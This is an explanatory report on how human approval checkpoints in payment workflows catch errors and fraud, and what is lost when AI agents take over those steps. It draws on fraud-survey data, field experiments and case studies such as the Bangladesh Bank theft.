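# Which human checkpoints in automated workflows catch errors and fraud

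## What a human checkpoint does and how its effect can be measured

A human checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a person must look, confirm, approve or act before the work continues. Examples include a manager signing off on a purchase and a developer clicking "allow" before a program runs a command. Organisations use checkpoints to catch mistakes and make theft harder, but the checkpoints add wage costs and slow the work.

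Many organisations are now removing human checkpoints. Ordinary software has long handled routine payments and claims, and AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money) can do much of the work that remained for people. The checkpoints being removed range from those that stopped a good deal of error and fraud to those that stopped almost nothing. A checkpoint is load-bearing if removing it, with everything else unchanged, lets through materially more harm. The procedure manual is a poor guide to which checkpoints are load-bearing, because it records what each step is for, and the person doing the step may be useful for a different reason.

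### One invoice, from request to payment

Suppose a company buys 40 office chairs for $9,000. In a fairly ordinary finance department, people handle that purchase at seven points.

| Step | What a person does | Official purpose | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A manager approves the purchase and the company sends an order | Keep spending within budget | Person stays |
| Supplier set-up | A clerk enters the supplier's name and bank account | Record where the money goes | Agent |
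| Delivery | A warehouse worker counts the chairs and signs | Confirm receipt | Person stays |
| Invoice entry | A clerk types in the invoice and compares it with the order and the receipt | Get the right figures into the books | Agent |
| Invoice approval | The manager whose budget pays signs | Authorise the cost | Person sees some or all, depending on settings |
| Payment | One employee prepares the weekly batch and another releases it | Send the money | Agent |
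| Reconciliation | Another employee compares the bank statement with the books | Keep the books accurate | Agent |

The last column follows products that companies are already selling or testing. Oracle (2025) announced a Payables Agent that reads invoices, matches them to orders and receipts, runs tax, policy and fraud checks, and routes them for approval and payment. According to Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control*, if an invoice fails a check, processing stops until a user cancels it, corrects it or overrides the flag. Unflagged invoices move on towards payment, and by default the screen where staff handle invoices lists only those that need attention. A person therefore still looks at invoices that seem unusual, but whether anyone looks at the normal-looking ones depends on which approvals the company keeps.

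Other products cover rows further down the table. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a suite that sets up vendors, processes and pays invoices, and reconciles the accounts, asking for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a first live pilot, in October, in which agents start and complete approved invoice payments through suppliers' own websites. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* describes invoice capture as already running without people at many organisations, but warns buyers that the "agentic" label is far more common than real autonomy.

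### What the person was doing besides deciding

The clerk who types in the chair invoice is officially doing data entry, which an agent does faster. But the clerk has also typed in this supplier's last ten invoices and may notice that the bank account has changed. No procedure requires this check. When the clerk does notice, it is because typing in the invoice involves handling the account number.

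A person can also use knowledge that isn't recorded in any system. The manager who signs the invoice may remember that six of the chairs arrived broken and went back, even though nobody updated the receipt. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on safety engineering, argues more generally that designers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to control, although few of their solutions would work without it.

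Delay can also give people time to notice an error before the money leaves the account. If somebody approves an invoice on Monday and the company pays it on Friday, the supplier may write in those four days to say that it billed twice. The weekly payment batch allows time for this, although nobody designed it to catch duplicate bills. Oracle's *Payments Agent for Payment Options, Offers, and Execution* presents the move from scheduled payment runs to continuous payment as a gain. It probably is one for cash management, but it leaves less time for errors to surface before the company pays.

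Checkpoints also deter fraud. An employee who knows that a colleague will read every new supplier's details may never try to invent a supplier. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rulebook that GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, writes for federal managers, lists deterrence among the effects of controls that make detection and prosecution more likely. A person at a checkpoint can often stop more than the item under review. An employee who sees three strange invoices in a morning can hold the whole batch and investigate, whereas a rule that flags a strange invoice holds only that invoice.

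Removing a step removes all of this together, even if the replacement makes the official decision better than the person did.

### The arithmetic of harm prevented

The effect of a checkpoint comes down to a product of five quantities and one awkward addition:

*Harm prevented = items × share harmful × share missed by the other checks × catch rate on those × loss per item, plus deterrence.*

A checkpoint's catch rate is the share of the harmful items reaching it that it stops. Multiplying the first four factors gives the marginal catch, meaning the harmful items that this checkpoint stops and no other check would have.

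Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments in a quarter and 20 of them are wrong. Matching software stops 16 of the 20. A human reviewer then checks every payment the software passed and stops one of the remaining four wrong ones. The marginal catch is 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.2 × 0.25, or one payment. If the average wrong payment costs $9,000, the reviewer saves that amount each quarter. At two minutes per payment, the review takes about 330 hours, which costs about $13,000 at $40 an hour. On these invented numbers, the company should drop the review.

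A reviewer can also deter wrong payments. If the number of wrong payments rises from 20 to 30 once staff learn that nobody reviews them, and the software still stops four in five, six go out, compared with three when the reviewer is in place. The reviewer therefore prevents three wrong payments, worth $27,000, but two of the three never appear in any record because nobody attempts them. Including deterrence reverses the verdict on the reviewer, although it is the hardest term to measure.

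The order of the checks can also be misleading. If the same reviewer checks payments before the software does and stops nine of the 20 wrong ones, the log will show nine catches for the reviewer. If the software would have stopped eight of those anyway, the reviewer's marginal catch is still one.

An average loss also hides rare, very large losses. If one bad payment in a thousand is for $50 million, the checkpoint's value depends almost entirely on whether the reviewer would stop that payment, and a catch rate measured on ordinary invoices is weak evidence of that. The formula also leaves out the harm a checkpoint does by rejecting or delaying good payments, which a company has to subtract from the losses prevented.

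As the formula shows, an approval rate (the share of all items that a reviewer passes) reveals little about how many errors the reviewer catches. In the example, the reviewer sees 9,984 payments, of which four are wrong. An approval rate of 97% means about 300 rejections, which might include all four wrong payments or none of them, so the catch rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. A perfect reviewer, who rejects only the four wrong payments, approves 99.96%, and somebody who clicks "approve" without looking approves 100%. When harmful items are this rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often the reviewer rejects good payments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which likewise reveals little about how many harmful actions they catch.

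### What automation leaves for people to do

A reviewer's catch rate depends in large part on the job, though companies tend to attribute it to how careful the reviewer is. The classic statement of this is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who was writing about chemical plants and cockpits. She observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These leftover tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the main one is watching for rare failures.

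People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The traditional remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but this does not work reliably because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". For the same reason, a clerk can't be assumed to notice a changed bank account. People who only monitor also lose their skills because they stop practising. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would lack.

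A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the system weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. This difficulty applies fairly strongly to AI agents.

Approval fatigue is the office form of the vigilance problem. People's attention declines when they approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. In terms of the formula, better software lowers the value of the reviewer who checks after it in two ways. If the software stops 19 of the 20 wrong payments, the reviewer can catch at most one, and is less likely to catch it because wrong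 payments now reach them only once a quarter.

This is a decent argument for removing some checkpoints, and official guidance partly accepts it. GAO says automated controls tend to be more reliable because they are less open to human error, and it allows approvals without human intervention for lower-risk transactions, with manual review of whatever the system flags. But Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply to every human step. Bainbridge also concludes that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, which fits an employee who has an afternoon to check one flagged invoice by phone better than one who has to click through 400 invoices.

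### When a second person helps

Segregation of duties guards against error and dishonesty by dividing a transaction so that no single person can request, approve, pay and record it. It assumes that two people are much less likely to collude in wrongdoing than one person is to attempt it alone, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* explains. GAO notes that the division cannot rule out fraud by employees who act together.

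The two-person rule is narrower and requires a second person to approve or repeat a particular step, as when one employee prepares a payment batch and another releases it. Banks call one form of it maker-checker. The US security standard *NIST SP 800-53*, as reproduced by G5 Cyber Security, calls the rule dual authorization and suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

AI agents strain both arrangements. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to a company's email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. All seven steps in the table might remain, with the same agent performing four of them.

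A second check adds more when it is more independent of the first, meaning that it uses different information, rules or incentives, so the two are less likely to fail together. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* retells an illustration by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. If a car has two separate brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. With a third circuit, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the circuits fail independently. Two managers who read the same forged invoice are much less independent, because the same forgery can fool both.

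Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, explained why extra human checkers often catch fewer errors than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. When many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. An added component can introduce a fault that disables all the others, as when an additional aircraft engine catches fire and destroys the plane. Added safety can also lead an organisation to take more risk. In Sagan's reading, managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in unusual cold because they trusted the backup seal in the booster joint even though they doubted the primary one, and the cold disabled both.

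The mechanism that matters most for approvals is what Sagan called "social shirking". Unlike backup pumps, people who back each other up know about each other, and each may make less effort in the belief that somebody else will do the work. For example, the manager signs the chair invoice because accounts has already matched it, and accounts then pays it because the manager signed.

Nobody knows how large this effect is. Sagan illustrated it with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off each guard's effectiveness. Two guards are then 60% effective each and, if their failures are otherwise independent, 84% effective together, against about 94% with no shirking. A third guard adds nothing, and six guards are useless. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that these results depend heavily on the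 assumption of a fixed 15-point loss. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the total climbs above 90% and never collapses. Bunn also pointed out that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible, and that no public data existed on how strong the shirking was. A later simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, though a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. A payments department can most safely assume that a second signature adds less than the calculation for independent checks suggests, and it would have to measure how much less.

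### Finding out what a checkpoint catches

Measuring a checkpoint's catch rate requires a count of all the harmful items that reached it, including those it missed. Companies rarely have this count, because people who commit fraud hide it. Successful catches are also hard to count because they often leave no record. For example, a clerk might call a supplier about an odd total, learn that somebody attached the wrong file, and enter the correct invoice. The clerk has prevented an overpayment, but the system records only an ordinary invoice.

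The available evidence runs, from strongest to weakest, through randomised removal, seeded-error tests, before-and-after or side-by-side comparisons, reconstructed incidents, and correlations.

Randomised removal lets chance decide which items skip the checkpoint, then compares the harm in both groups, as researchers did with second readers in hospitals. It measures the marginal catch directly, because all the other checks stay in place. But wrong payments are rare, so the trial has to be large. In the worked example, ignoring deterrence, four wrong payments per 10,000 go out without the reviewer and three with the reviewer. Detecting that difference at 5% significance and 80% power takes roughly 550,000 payments in each group. Auditors also have to check both groups equally thoroughly afterwards. And if staff cannot tell which payments will skip review, they stay deterred from tampering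 with any of them, so the trial understates the harm full removal would do. Randomising whole offices, and telling them, would avoid this problem but require a still larger trial.

A seeded-error test gets around the rarity of real errors by placing known errors in the normal flow of work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Fifty seeds are enough for a rough answer, since 13 catches would put the true rate between about 15% and 40%. The result can be too high or too low. Nuclear sites stage mock attacks, but Bunn noted that the defenders know when the test is happening and that it is only a test, which presumably makes them look more alert than they are on a normal night. Frequent seeds may also make reviewers more attentive, because errors become less rare. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting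 the system. Testers can also easily make the mistake of planting errors that the software would have stopped, in which case the test measures a catch rate but not the marginal catch, which is what the reviewer adds to the software. Even a well-designed test doesn't measure deterrence or the value of delay.

Most organisations can estimate a checkpoint's effect only by comparing losses before and after its removal, or between reviewed and unreviewed transactions. Companies tend to remove approvals when they install new software, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. The checkpoint may also have been where errors were discovered, in which case recorded errors fall after its removal while actual errors rise. If a company reviews only its riskiest payments, those payments may well show more losses than the rest, which makes the review look useless or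 harmful even if it prevents some losses.

Reconstructions of incidents, such as court findings and official inquiries, are the best source on how checkpoints work and fail. They can show who saw which screen, what each approver assumed about the others, and which step finally stopped the damage. They are a poor guide to how often checkpoints fail, because inquiries follow disasters. An inquiry into a payment that passed three approvals shows that all three can fail together, but not how many bad payments they had stopped in the preceding ten years. Investigators also know the outcome, so a warning that was one of fifty that day can look obvious in the report.

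Correlations are the weakest evidence of a checkpoint's effect. If companies that require a review lose less to fraud than companies that do not, the review may be the reason, but those companies may also have better auditors and more honest managers. Bias can also make a checkpoint look less effective than it is, because a company that has just lost money to fraud is likely to add one. Any such comparison also covers only discovered fraud.

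## Approvals, reviews and staff tips in company fraud

Much of the money employees steal from their employers goes out as ordinary-looking payments to suppliers. The thief has to get a false supplier, price or account number past the people who handle the purchase, so company fraud is a natural place to look for evidence on whether those people catch false details.

### How a false payment gets through

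An employee of the company that buys 40 office chairs for $9,000 could steal from it by inventing a supplier. The employee registers a company, gets it onto the supplier list and sends an invoice from it. The clerk who sets up suppliers is the first obstacle, if the clerk checks that the company exists and doesn't just type in the form. The invoice must then match an order and a receipt, and since no chairs arrived, the thief has to forge the receipt. Billing for services is much easier because there is no delivery to check. Only the approving manager would know whether the work was done, and sometimes that manager is committing the fraud.

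An inflated invoice might charge for 44 chairs when 40 were delivered, or $250 a chair when the order price was $225. Matching the invoice against the order and the delivery record works well for catching this, and software can do it at least as reliably as a clerk. Companies usually accept small differences to avoid delaying good invoices, which lets suppliers overcharge by less than the limit.

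Kickbacks are harder to catch. The manager agrees to pay $275 a chair, and the supplier privately hands back part of the extra $2,000. They agreed on the inflated price before anybody wrote the order, so the order, receipt and invoice all agree, and matching them won't reveal the fraud. To catch it, somebody has to know what chairs cost or wonder why the manager always picks the same supplier.

In an altered payment, the purchase is honest and the theft comes at the end. An employee with access to the supplier record or the payment file swaps in a different bank account. The colleague who releases the weekly batch sees a familiar name and the right amount. Reconciliation may not help either, because $9,000 left the bank and the books show a payment of $9,000. The fraud surfaces when somebody compares account numbers or when the real supplier phones to ask for the money. (Outsiders posing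 as suppliers exploit the same weakness.)

### How investigators' cases came to light

The largest collection of cases is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked certified examiners to describe the largest insider fraud they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, from 143 countries and territories. Each investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it.

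Purchasing and payment frauds are common in the sample. Corruption, which includes kickbacks, appears in 45% of all cases and in 83% of those where the thief worked in a purchasing department. Billing schemes, meaning fake suppliers, inflated invoices and personal purchases on the company's account, appear in 21% of all cases, and tampering with cheques or electronic payments in 10%. In 39% of all cases the thief created false paper documents, which is a problem for any check that consists of comparing documents.

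Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audit came next with 15%, then management review with 13%. Document examination and account reconciliation each found 5%, and 4% were discovered by accident. Automated transaction or data monitoring first detected 3%.

These shares describe how companies discover frauds that have already got past the routine checks. They aren't catch rates, because the examiners' cases mostly leave out payments that a checkpoint stopped immediately. If a clerk refuses a strange invoice or a program blocks it, the company loses nothing and probably never calls an investigator. The median billing scheme ran for 14 months, so whatever approvals and matching the company had failed to stop it for more than a year before something else exposed it.

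The 3% for automated monitoring is also low because the examiner may well credit internal audit when a program flags a payment and an internal auditor follows it up. A lack of software doesn't seem to explain the low figure, since 82% of organisations in ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) use at least one kind of data analysis against fraud, and roughly half look for anomalies or apply automated red flags. Most of the frauds started in 2024 or earlier, so the 3% is weak evidence about what current AI agents could find.

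### Tips from people who see the work

Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Given the share of frauds detected by tips, employees' tips exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds, more than internal audit did. Vendors' tips exposed about 5%, more than automated monitoring did.

Almost none of the staff who report fraud appear as a control on a process chart. The chart shows an accounts clerk entering invoices, but doesn't show the clerk noticing that a new consulting firm's invoices are numbered 1, 2 and 3, as if the firm had no other customers. It also leaves out the warehouse worker who was asked to sign for a delivery that never came. These employees notice fraud because they see the evidence in their daily work, and they can report it because they have colleagues and a boss. Among whistleblowers who went to a person rather than a formal hotline, the largest group,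 32%, told their direct supervisor.

Employees with fraud training were perhaps 20% more likely than those without it to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. ACFE, which recommends training to encourage tips, reports that they were more than twice as likely, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had been trained and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations in the study trained their employees, so about two-thirds of whistleblowers would have been trained even if training made no difference. The 20% estimate adjusts for this. Being in a position to see the fraud probably matters more than training.

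If an AI agent takes over supplier set-up, invoice entry, payment and reconciliation, a manager who invents a consulting firm may be the only employee who ever sees its invoices, leaving no one else inside the company to report the fraud. Outsiders can still report some problems. A supplier whose payment went astray will complain, and a competitor that keeps losing to a higher bid may do the same, but a fake supplier has no such victim outside the company.

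On the other hand, a clerk who leaves the process can no longer steal through it. Accounting staff committed 13% of the frauds in the study, and 27% of their cases involved payment tampering. The median loss was $50,000 when an ordinary employee was the thief, $125,000 for a manager and $475,000 for an owner or executive. Replacing clerks therefore removes the people whose thefts tend to be smallest, but they are also potential witnesses to larger frauds by the managers and executives who remain. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of those larger frauds come to light through junior staff, which is hard to know.

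An agent that reads every invoice could also flag the suspicious numbering, perhaps more consistently than a tired clerk. But the flag can replace a tip only if it goes to someone other than the manager who approves the invoice. A clerk who distrusts the manager can go to internal audit, whereas the company has to decide in advance where an agent's warnings go.

### Why every control seems to work

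ACFE also asked which controls each organisation had when the fraud occurred, and compared losses at organisations with and without each control. The timing matters because 80% of the organisations changed their controls afterwards.

| Control | Organisations with it | Median loss with | Median loss without | Median months with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 / 18 |
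| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 / 16 |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 / 18 |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 / 16 |
| Job rotation or compulsory holiday | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 / 12 |
| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 / 12 |
| Internal audit department | 80% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 / 18 |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 / 17 |

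Fraud losses are 55% lower at companies with management review, but the review may not account for the whole difference. Losses are also 50% lower at companies with a code of conduct, which most employees read only once. They are 36% lower at companies with support programmes, which offer counselling for things like debt and addiction. That is a slightly larger difference than for hotlines or internal audit departments. Counselling might prevent some thefts by desperate people, but it's hard to see why it would outperform the auditors. A simpler explanation is that companies with counselling and codes of conduct tend to be better run in many other ways.

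All 18 controls in the study are associated with lower losses, by 37% on average. These reductions can't plausibly all be separate causal effects, because a company with all 18 controls would then lose about one four-thousandth as much as a company with none. Companies tend to have several controls at once, so the reduction measured for each one includes the effects of the others. ACFE mostly describes the relationship as an association, though in one place it writes that the presence of a control "reduced fraud losses by more than one-third".

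Company size explains little of the gaps in the table, even though small businesses have far fewer controls. Median losses were $126,000 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and between $100,000 and $123,000 at larger ones, a difference too small to produce those gaps. The thief's rank may explain more. An owner who dominates a company can both steal more and do without a management review. In that case, the review is missing because of the owner's power, and adding one on paper would change little.

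Including only detected frauds also distorts the comparison. Imagine three companies with management review and three without, where in each group one company loses $20,000, one loses $100,000 and one loses $300,000. The reviews detect all three frauds, so the median loss is $100,000. Without reviews, the $20,000 theft goes unnoticed, so the median of the two known frauds is $200,000. Review appears to halve losses, although both groups lost the same amount. Deterrence has the opposite effect, because if reviews deter small thefts, only the larger ones remain in the sample and review looks less effective than it is. The survey data can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

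Proactive data monitoring, in the table's second row, is associated with a 53% lower loss, practically the same as management review, so the table is equally good evidence for software and for human reviewers. A rough calculation suggests that neither control is usually the first to expose a fraud. Management review was in place at 71% of organisations and first exposed 13% of the frauds, so where it existed it made the discovery in at most about one case in five. The same calculation for data monitoring gives about one in sixteen. If either control does halve losses, most of the effect must come from something other than making the first discovery, such as discouraging people from stealing as much or giving auditors leads.

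Examiners also judged, with hindsight, the main weakness behind each fraud. They blamed a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, somebody overriding a control in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. The override figure is more informative because in those cases a control existed and somebody got around it. An automated system that lets a user release a flagged invoice has the same weakness, so it matters who holds that permission and whether anybody else sees when it is used.

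### The stand-in who sees the books

Unlike most controls, job rotation and compulsory holidays don't involve examining particular transactions. Many frauds need regular maintenance. An employee who has pocketed one customer's payment may cover the shortfall with the next customer's, and then has to keep doing so every week. Someone who redirects supplier payments has to take the supplier's calls personally. During a two-week absence, a stand-in opens the post, takes the calls and sees the books. In ACFE's cases, the median loss was $250,000 when the fraudster had refused to take holidays, compared with $104,000 overall, although someone whose fraud has grown large also has more reason to stay at work.

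Better evidence that a successor changes behaviour comes from a bank in Argentina. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied loan officers who rated their business borrowers each month from 1, the safest, to 5. The officers also managed those borrowers, so a bad rating reflected badly on their own work. Bank policy recommended that an officer keep a borrower for no more than three years, so the chance of a handover jumped at a date that depended only on when the relationship had begun. This makes the comparison much less prone to confounding than one between companies that rotate staff and companies that don't.

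During the first two years, the officers' ratings became less useful and more favorable than those that other banks gave the same firms. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, once the researchers controlled for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, with a handover approaching, the gap in default probability between the two groups was 28 percentage points. A second set of ratings, which an algorithm calculated from financial data without the officer's discretion, showed no such pattern, so the firms themselves were probably not changing on a three-year cycle.

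The officers were responding to the prospect of a successor, since the same improvement appeared in relationships where no handover took place in the third year. An officer who downgraded a borrower in that year lost about 15% of the firms in their portfolio, but the damage was two to four times as great if the successor exposed the problem, so officers were better off reporting it first. Downgrades were ten times more likely in the third year than after the handover. A bank that judged rotation by the number of problems new officers discovered would therefore have found very few and might have scrapped a policy that was working well.

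Hiding bad news about a borrower is less serious than stealing, and a thief can't confess and keep most of the portfolio. So the result supports the mechanism behind compulsory holidays but doesn't show how much fraud they prevent. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) point out in *Costs of Job Rotation* that rotation can also reduce effort. When the quality of work depends on information nobody can verify, management can't tell whether the old employee or the new one is to blame for a bad result, so both may try less hard.

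When an agent processes the invoices, a company can no longer uncover theft by sending a clerk on holiday and having somebody else do the work. The person who sets the agent's payment limits, or who clears the invoices it flags, might still have a theft to hide, and can now hold the same position all year without anybody taking over. A company could restore some of the check by having somebody else clear the flagged invoices for two weeks while the usual person has no access to the system. It would have to decide to do this, whereas clerks in a department cover for each other to some extent anyway.

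### When the second person joins in

A thief may get around a colleague's check by recruiting that colleague. Two or more people took part in 49% of ACFE's cases, and the median loss was $55,000 with one thief, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. Vendors were accomplices in 29% of cases, which fits the kickback pattern.

A high share of collusion among investigated frauds could mean either that segregation of duties works or that collusion is easy. If dividing up a transaction stops most lone thieves, groups will account for a larger share of the frauds that remain. The sample leaves out frauds that were prevented, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right, or conclude that segregation of duties fails half the time.

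Laboratory experiments can, though they are less realistic. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), participants played a bribery game. One player, the client, could offer an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the offer. An official who accepted could then spend 4 units on a favour that was worth 16 to the client and cost the public 24. The public was either four other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. A single official decided in some versions, while two had to agree in others. The two officials voted separately, voted again if they differed, and then had one minute to exchange messages. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect.

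Schikora found that corrupt deals succeeded more often with two officials than with one, both when each official received the full bribe and when they had to split it. A veto would be expected to make corruption rarer, because if each official would do the favour half the time and the two decided independently, both would agree only a quarter of the time. The messages suggest that pairs were more corrupt because arguments about making money dominated the conversation and displaced concern for the public, and because pairs were better than individuals at working out that reliable favours would bring more bribes in later rounds.

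The experiment is a fairly extreme case. Both officials profited from the bribe, so their incentives were identical, and they could talk but could not report each other. A second signatory in another department who has received no bribe is in a different position, and real segregation of duties gives people different tasks instead of having them vote on the same one. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a second signature can do no harm. *Do two bribe less than one* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested the effect of requiring two people to agree before offering a bribe. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Together, the results suggest that requiring two people can help or hurt depending on what they stand to gain, but good evidence from actual accounts departments is scarce.

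### Invoices that replaced approvals in Bihar

The closest thing to a randomised trial of removing payment approvals took place in the Indian state of Bihar, in a public jobs programme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid manual work a year. The programme had long paid wages to "ghost workers", who existed only on paper. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state government to randomise a reform across 195 administrative blocks with a population of 33 million (*E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, 2019).

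Under the old system, a village council received money in advance and asked for more when it ran out. Block officials inspected and ratified the request, and district officials then authorised the transfer, which took three months on average. The request did not list who had worked or how much they had earned. Those details went into a public database later, and after six months only about 60% of spending had been entered. Under the new system, the village official entered each worker's details first, which automatically triggered the transfer without block or district approval.

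Spending fell by 24% in the reformed areas. An independent household survey found no drop in employment, wages or completed projects, so the money saved had presumably been going to officials. The number of invented households in the official records fell by about 5% on the researchers' measure, and programme officials' median declared wealth was 14% lower than in the comparison areas. When India later introduced a similar reform nationally, spending on labour fell by 19%, and the reduction lasted for several years.

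Theft declined after the state removed two levels of human approval, but this doesn't show that the approvals were worthless, because the reform also required names before payment. The experiment didn't test removing the approvals while keeping the anonymous requests. Banerjee and colleagues note that that change alone could have increased theft. When higher officials demand a share of stolen money, the village official keeps less of it, so removing their approval could make stealing more rewarding.

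The old approvals did little, apparently because approvers saw only a total and a certificate that the last advance was spent, which they could not verify. With a list of names, an auditor can visit the village and ask whether those people exist, worked and got their wages. It matters that this happens soon after the work, since workers move away or forget. Such audits were a real possibility, as 64% of village councils in the study districts had at least one in the year to May 2013. The reform moved the useful human check from before the payment to after it, and gave the person doing it better information.

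The change delayed workers' wages, because payment now depended on village officials entering data, often at a computer in the block office. The state stopped the experiment after seven months under pressure from officials in the programme. They could point to falling spending and slower payments as signs of failure, because the household survey showing that employment had held up was not yet finished. Anyone who saw only the payment system's records at that point could easily have agreed with them.

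A separate experiment with purchasing officials in Punjab, Pakistan, supports a similar change. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, which summarises the work, says the elaborate checks officials faced before payment probably did more harm than good, and favours giving buyers more freedom while rigorously auditing what they bought. For the company with the chairs, this would mean dropping an approval at which a manager sees only a supplier's name and a total. Instead, someone from outside the department would count the chairs, check other sellers' prices, and phone the supplier to ask whether the money arrived.

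## Call-backs and bank staff who question a payment

An outsider can steal from a company by persuading an honest employee to send the money. Usually the criminal breaks into a supplier's email account, or registers an address that looks like the supplier's, and writes that the supplier has changed banks. In another version, the criminal poses as the chief executive and asks for an urgent, confidential transfer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, the bureau's name for these frauds, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint.

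### Why authorisation checks pass the payment

Suppose a criminal controls the chair supplier's email account and sends the clerk new bank details. The clerk updates the supplier record, the manager approves the $9,000 invoice, one employee prepares the weekly batch and another releases it. Software that checks authorisation passes the payment because each of them logged in properly, had permission and stayed within a limit. Matching passes it too, because everything except the owner of the account is genuine. The same is true when a dishonest employee swaps in another account number.

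Banks do better against criminals who pose as the account holder than against those who trick the real account holder into paying, which British banks call authorised fraud. In 2025, British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take with stolen cards, forged cheques or break-ins to online accounts, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Losses from those frauds fell by 5%, while losses from authorised fraud rose by 19% to £576 million.

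A call-back checks whether the supplier really changed its account, which the approvals don't. Before using the new details, the clerk phones the supplier on a number the company already had. The number can't come from the email or the attached invoice, because the criminal may have written both. The clerk phones instead of emailing because someone who controls the supplier's mailbox could reply to an email, but usually can't answer the supplier's phone. If the company requires a call for every change of details, the clerk doesn't need to suspect anything. That makes a call-back less vulnerable to approval fatigue than a signature, although a busy clerk can still skip the call or use the wrong number.

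The call also costs only about $7, if it takes ten minutes at $40 an hour. With a loss of $123,000 per fraud, calling about every change pays for itself if one change in 18,000 is fraudulent and the call exposes it. Reported frauds are probably larger than average, but if the loss were a tenth as large, the calls would still pay for themselves at one fraud in 1,800 changes.

Banks can do the same for each other. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to an account that criminals were using to collect stolen money. A month earlier, the FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze that account after a home buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million to it. The receiving bank therefore asked the Oregon bank whether the new payment instructions were valid. They weren't, and the Oregon bank recalled the money. Nobody in the city's approval chain knew about the earlier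 payment that had exposed the account.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, criminals impersonated the central bank of Bangladesh. Bangladesh Bank kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and moved them by sending orders over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. That July, Das and Spicer reported for Reuters that hackers had obtained the login of a SWIFT operator in Dhaka, installed malware and spent several days on test runs. On Thursday 4 February, after most of the staff in Dhaka had left for the weekend, the hackers sent New York 35 payment orders totalling $951 million.

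All 35 orders lacked the names of correspondent banks, the intermediaries that pass a transfer along, so the Fed rejected them. The hackers corrected the format and resent them later that day. Five orders, worth $101 million, then went through automatically because they had the right format and SWIFT had authenticated them.

Anyone who read the orders would have found them strange. Over the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 orders, fewer than two per working day, and none paid an individual. Now it had apparently sent 35 in about four hours, mostly to individuals. But the Fed usually looked for unusual patterns the day after a payment request, while credit card companies were already doing so in real time.

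| Money at stake | What happened | Software, people or luck |
|---|---|---|
| $951m, first attempt | The Fed rejected all 35 orders over their format | A format rule, which the hackers soon satisfied |
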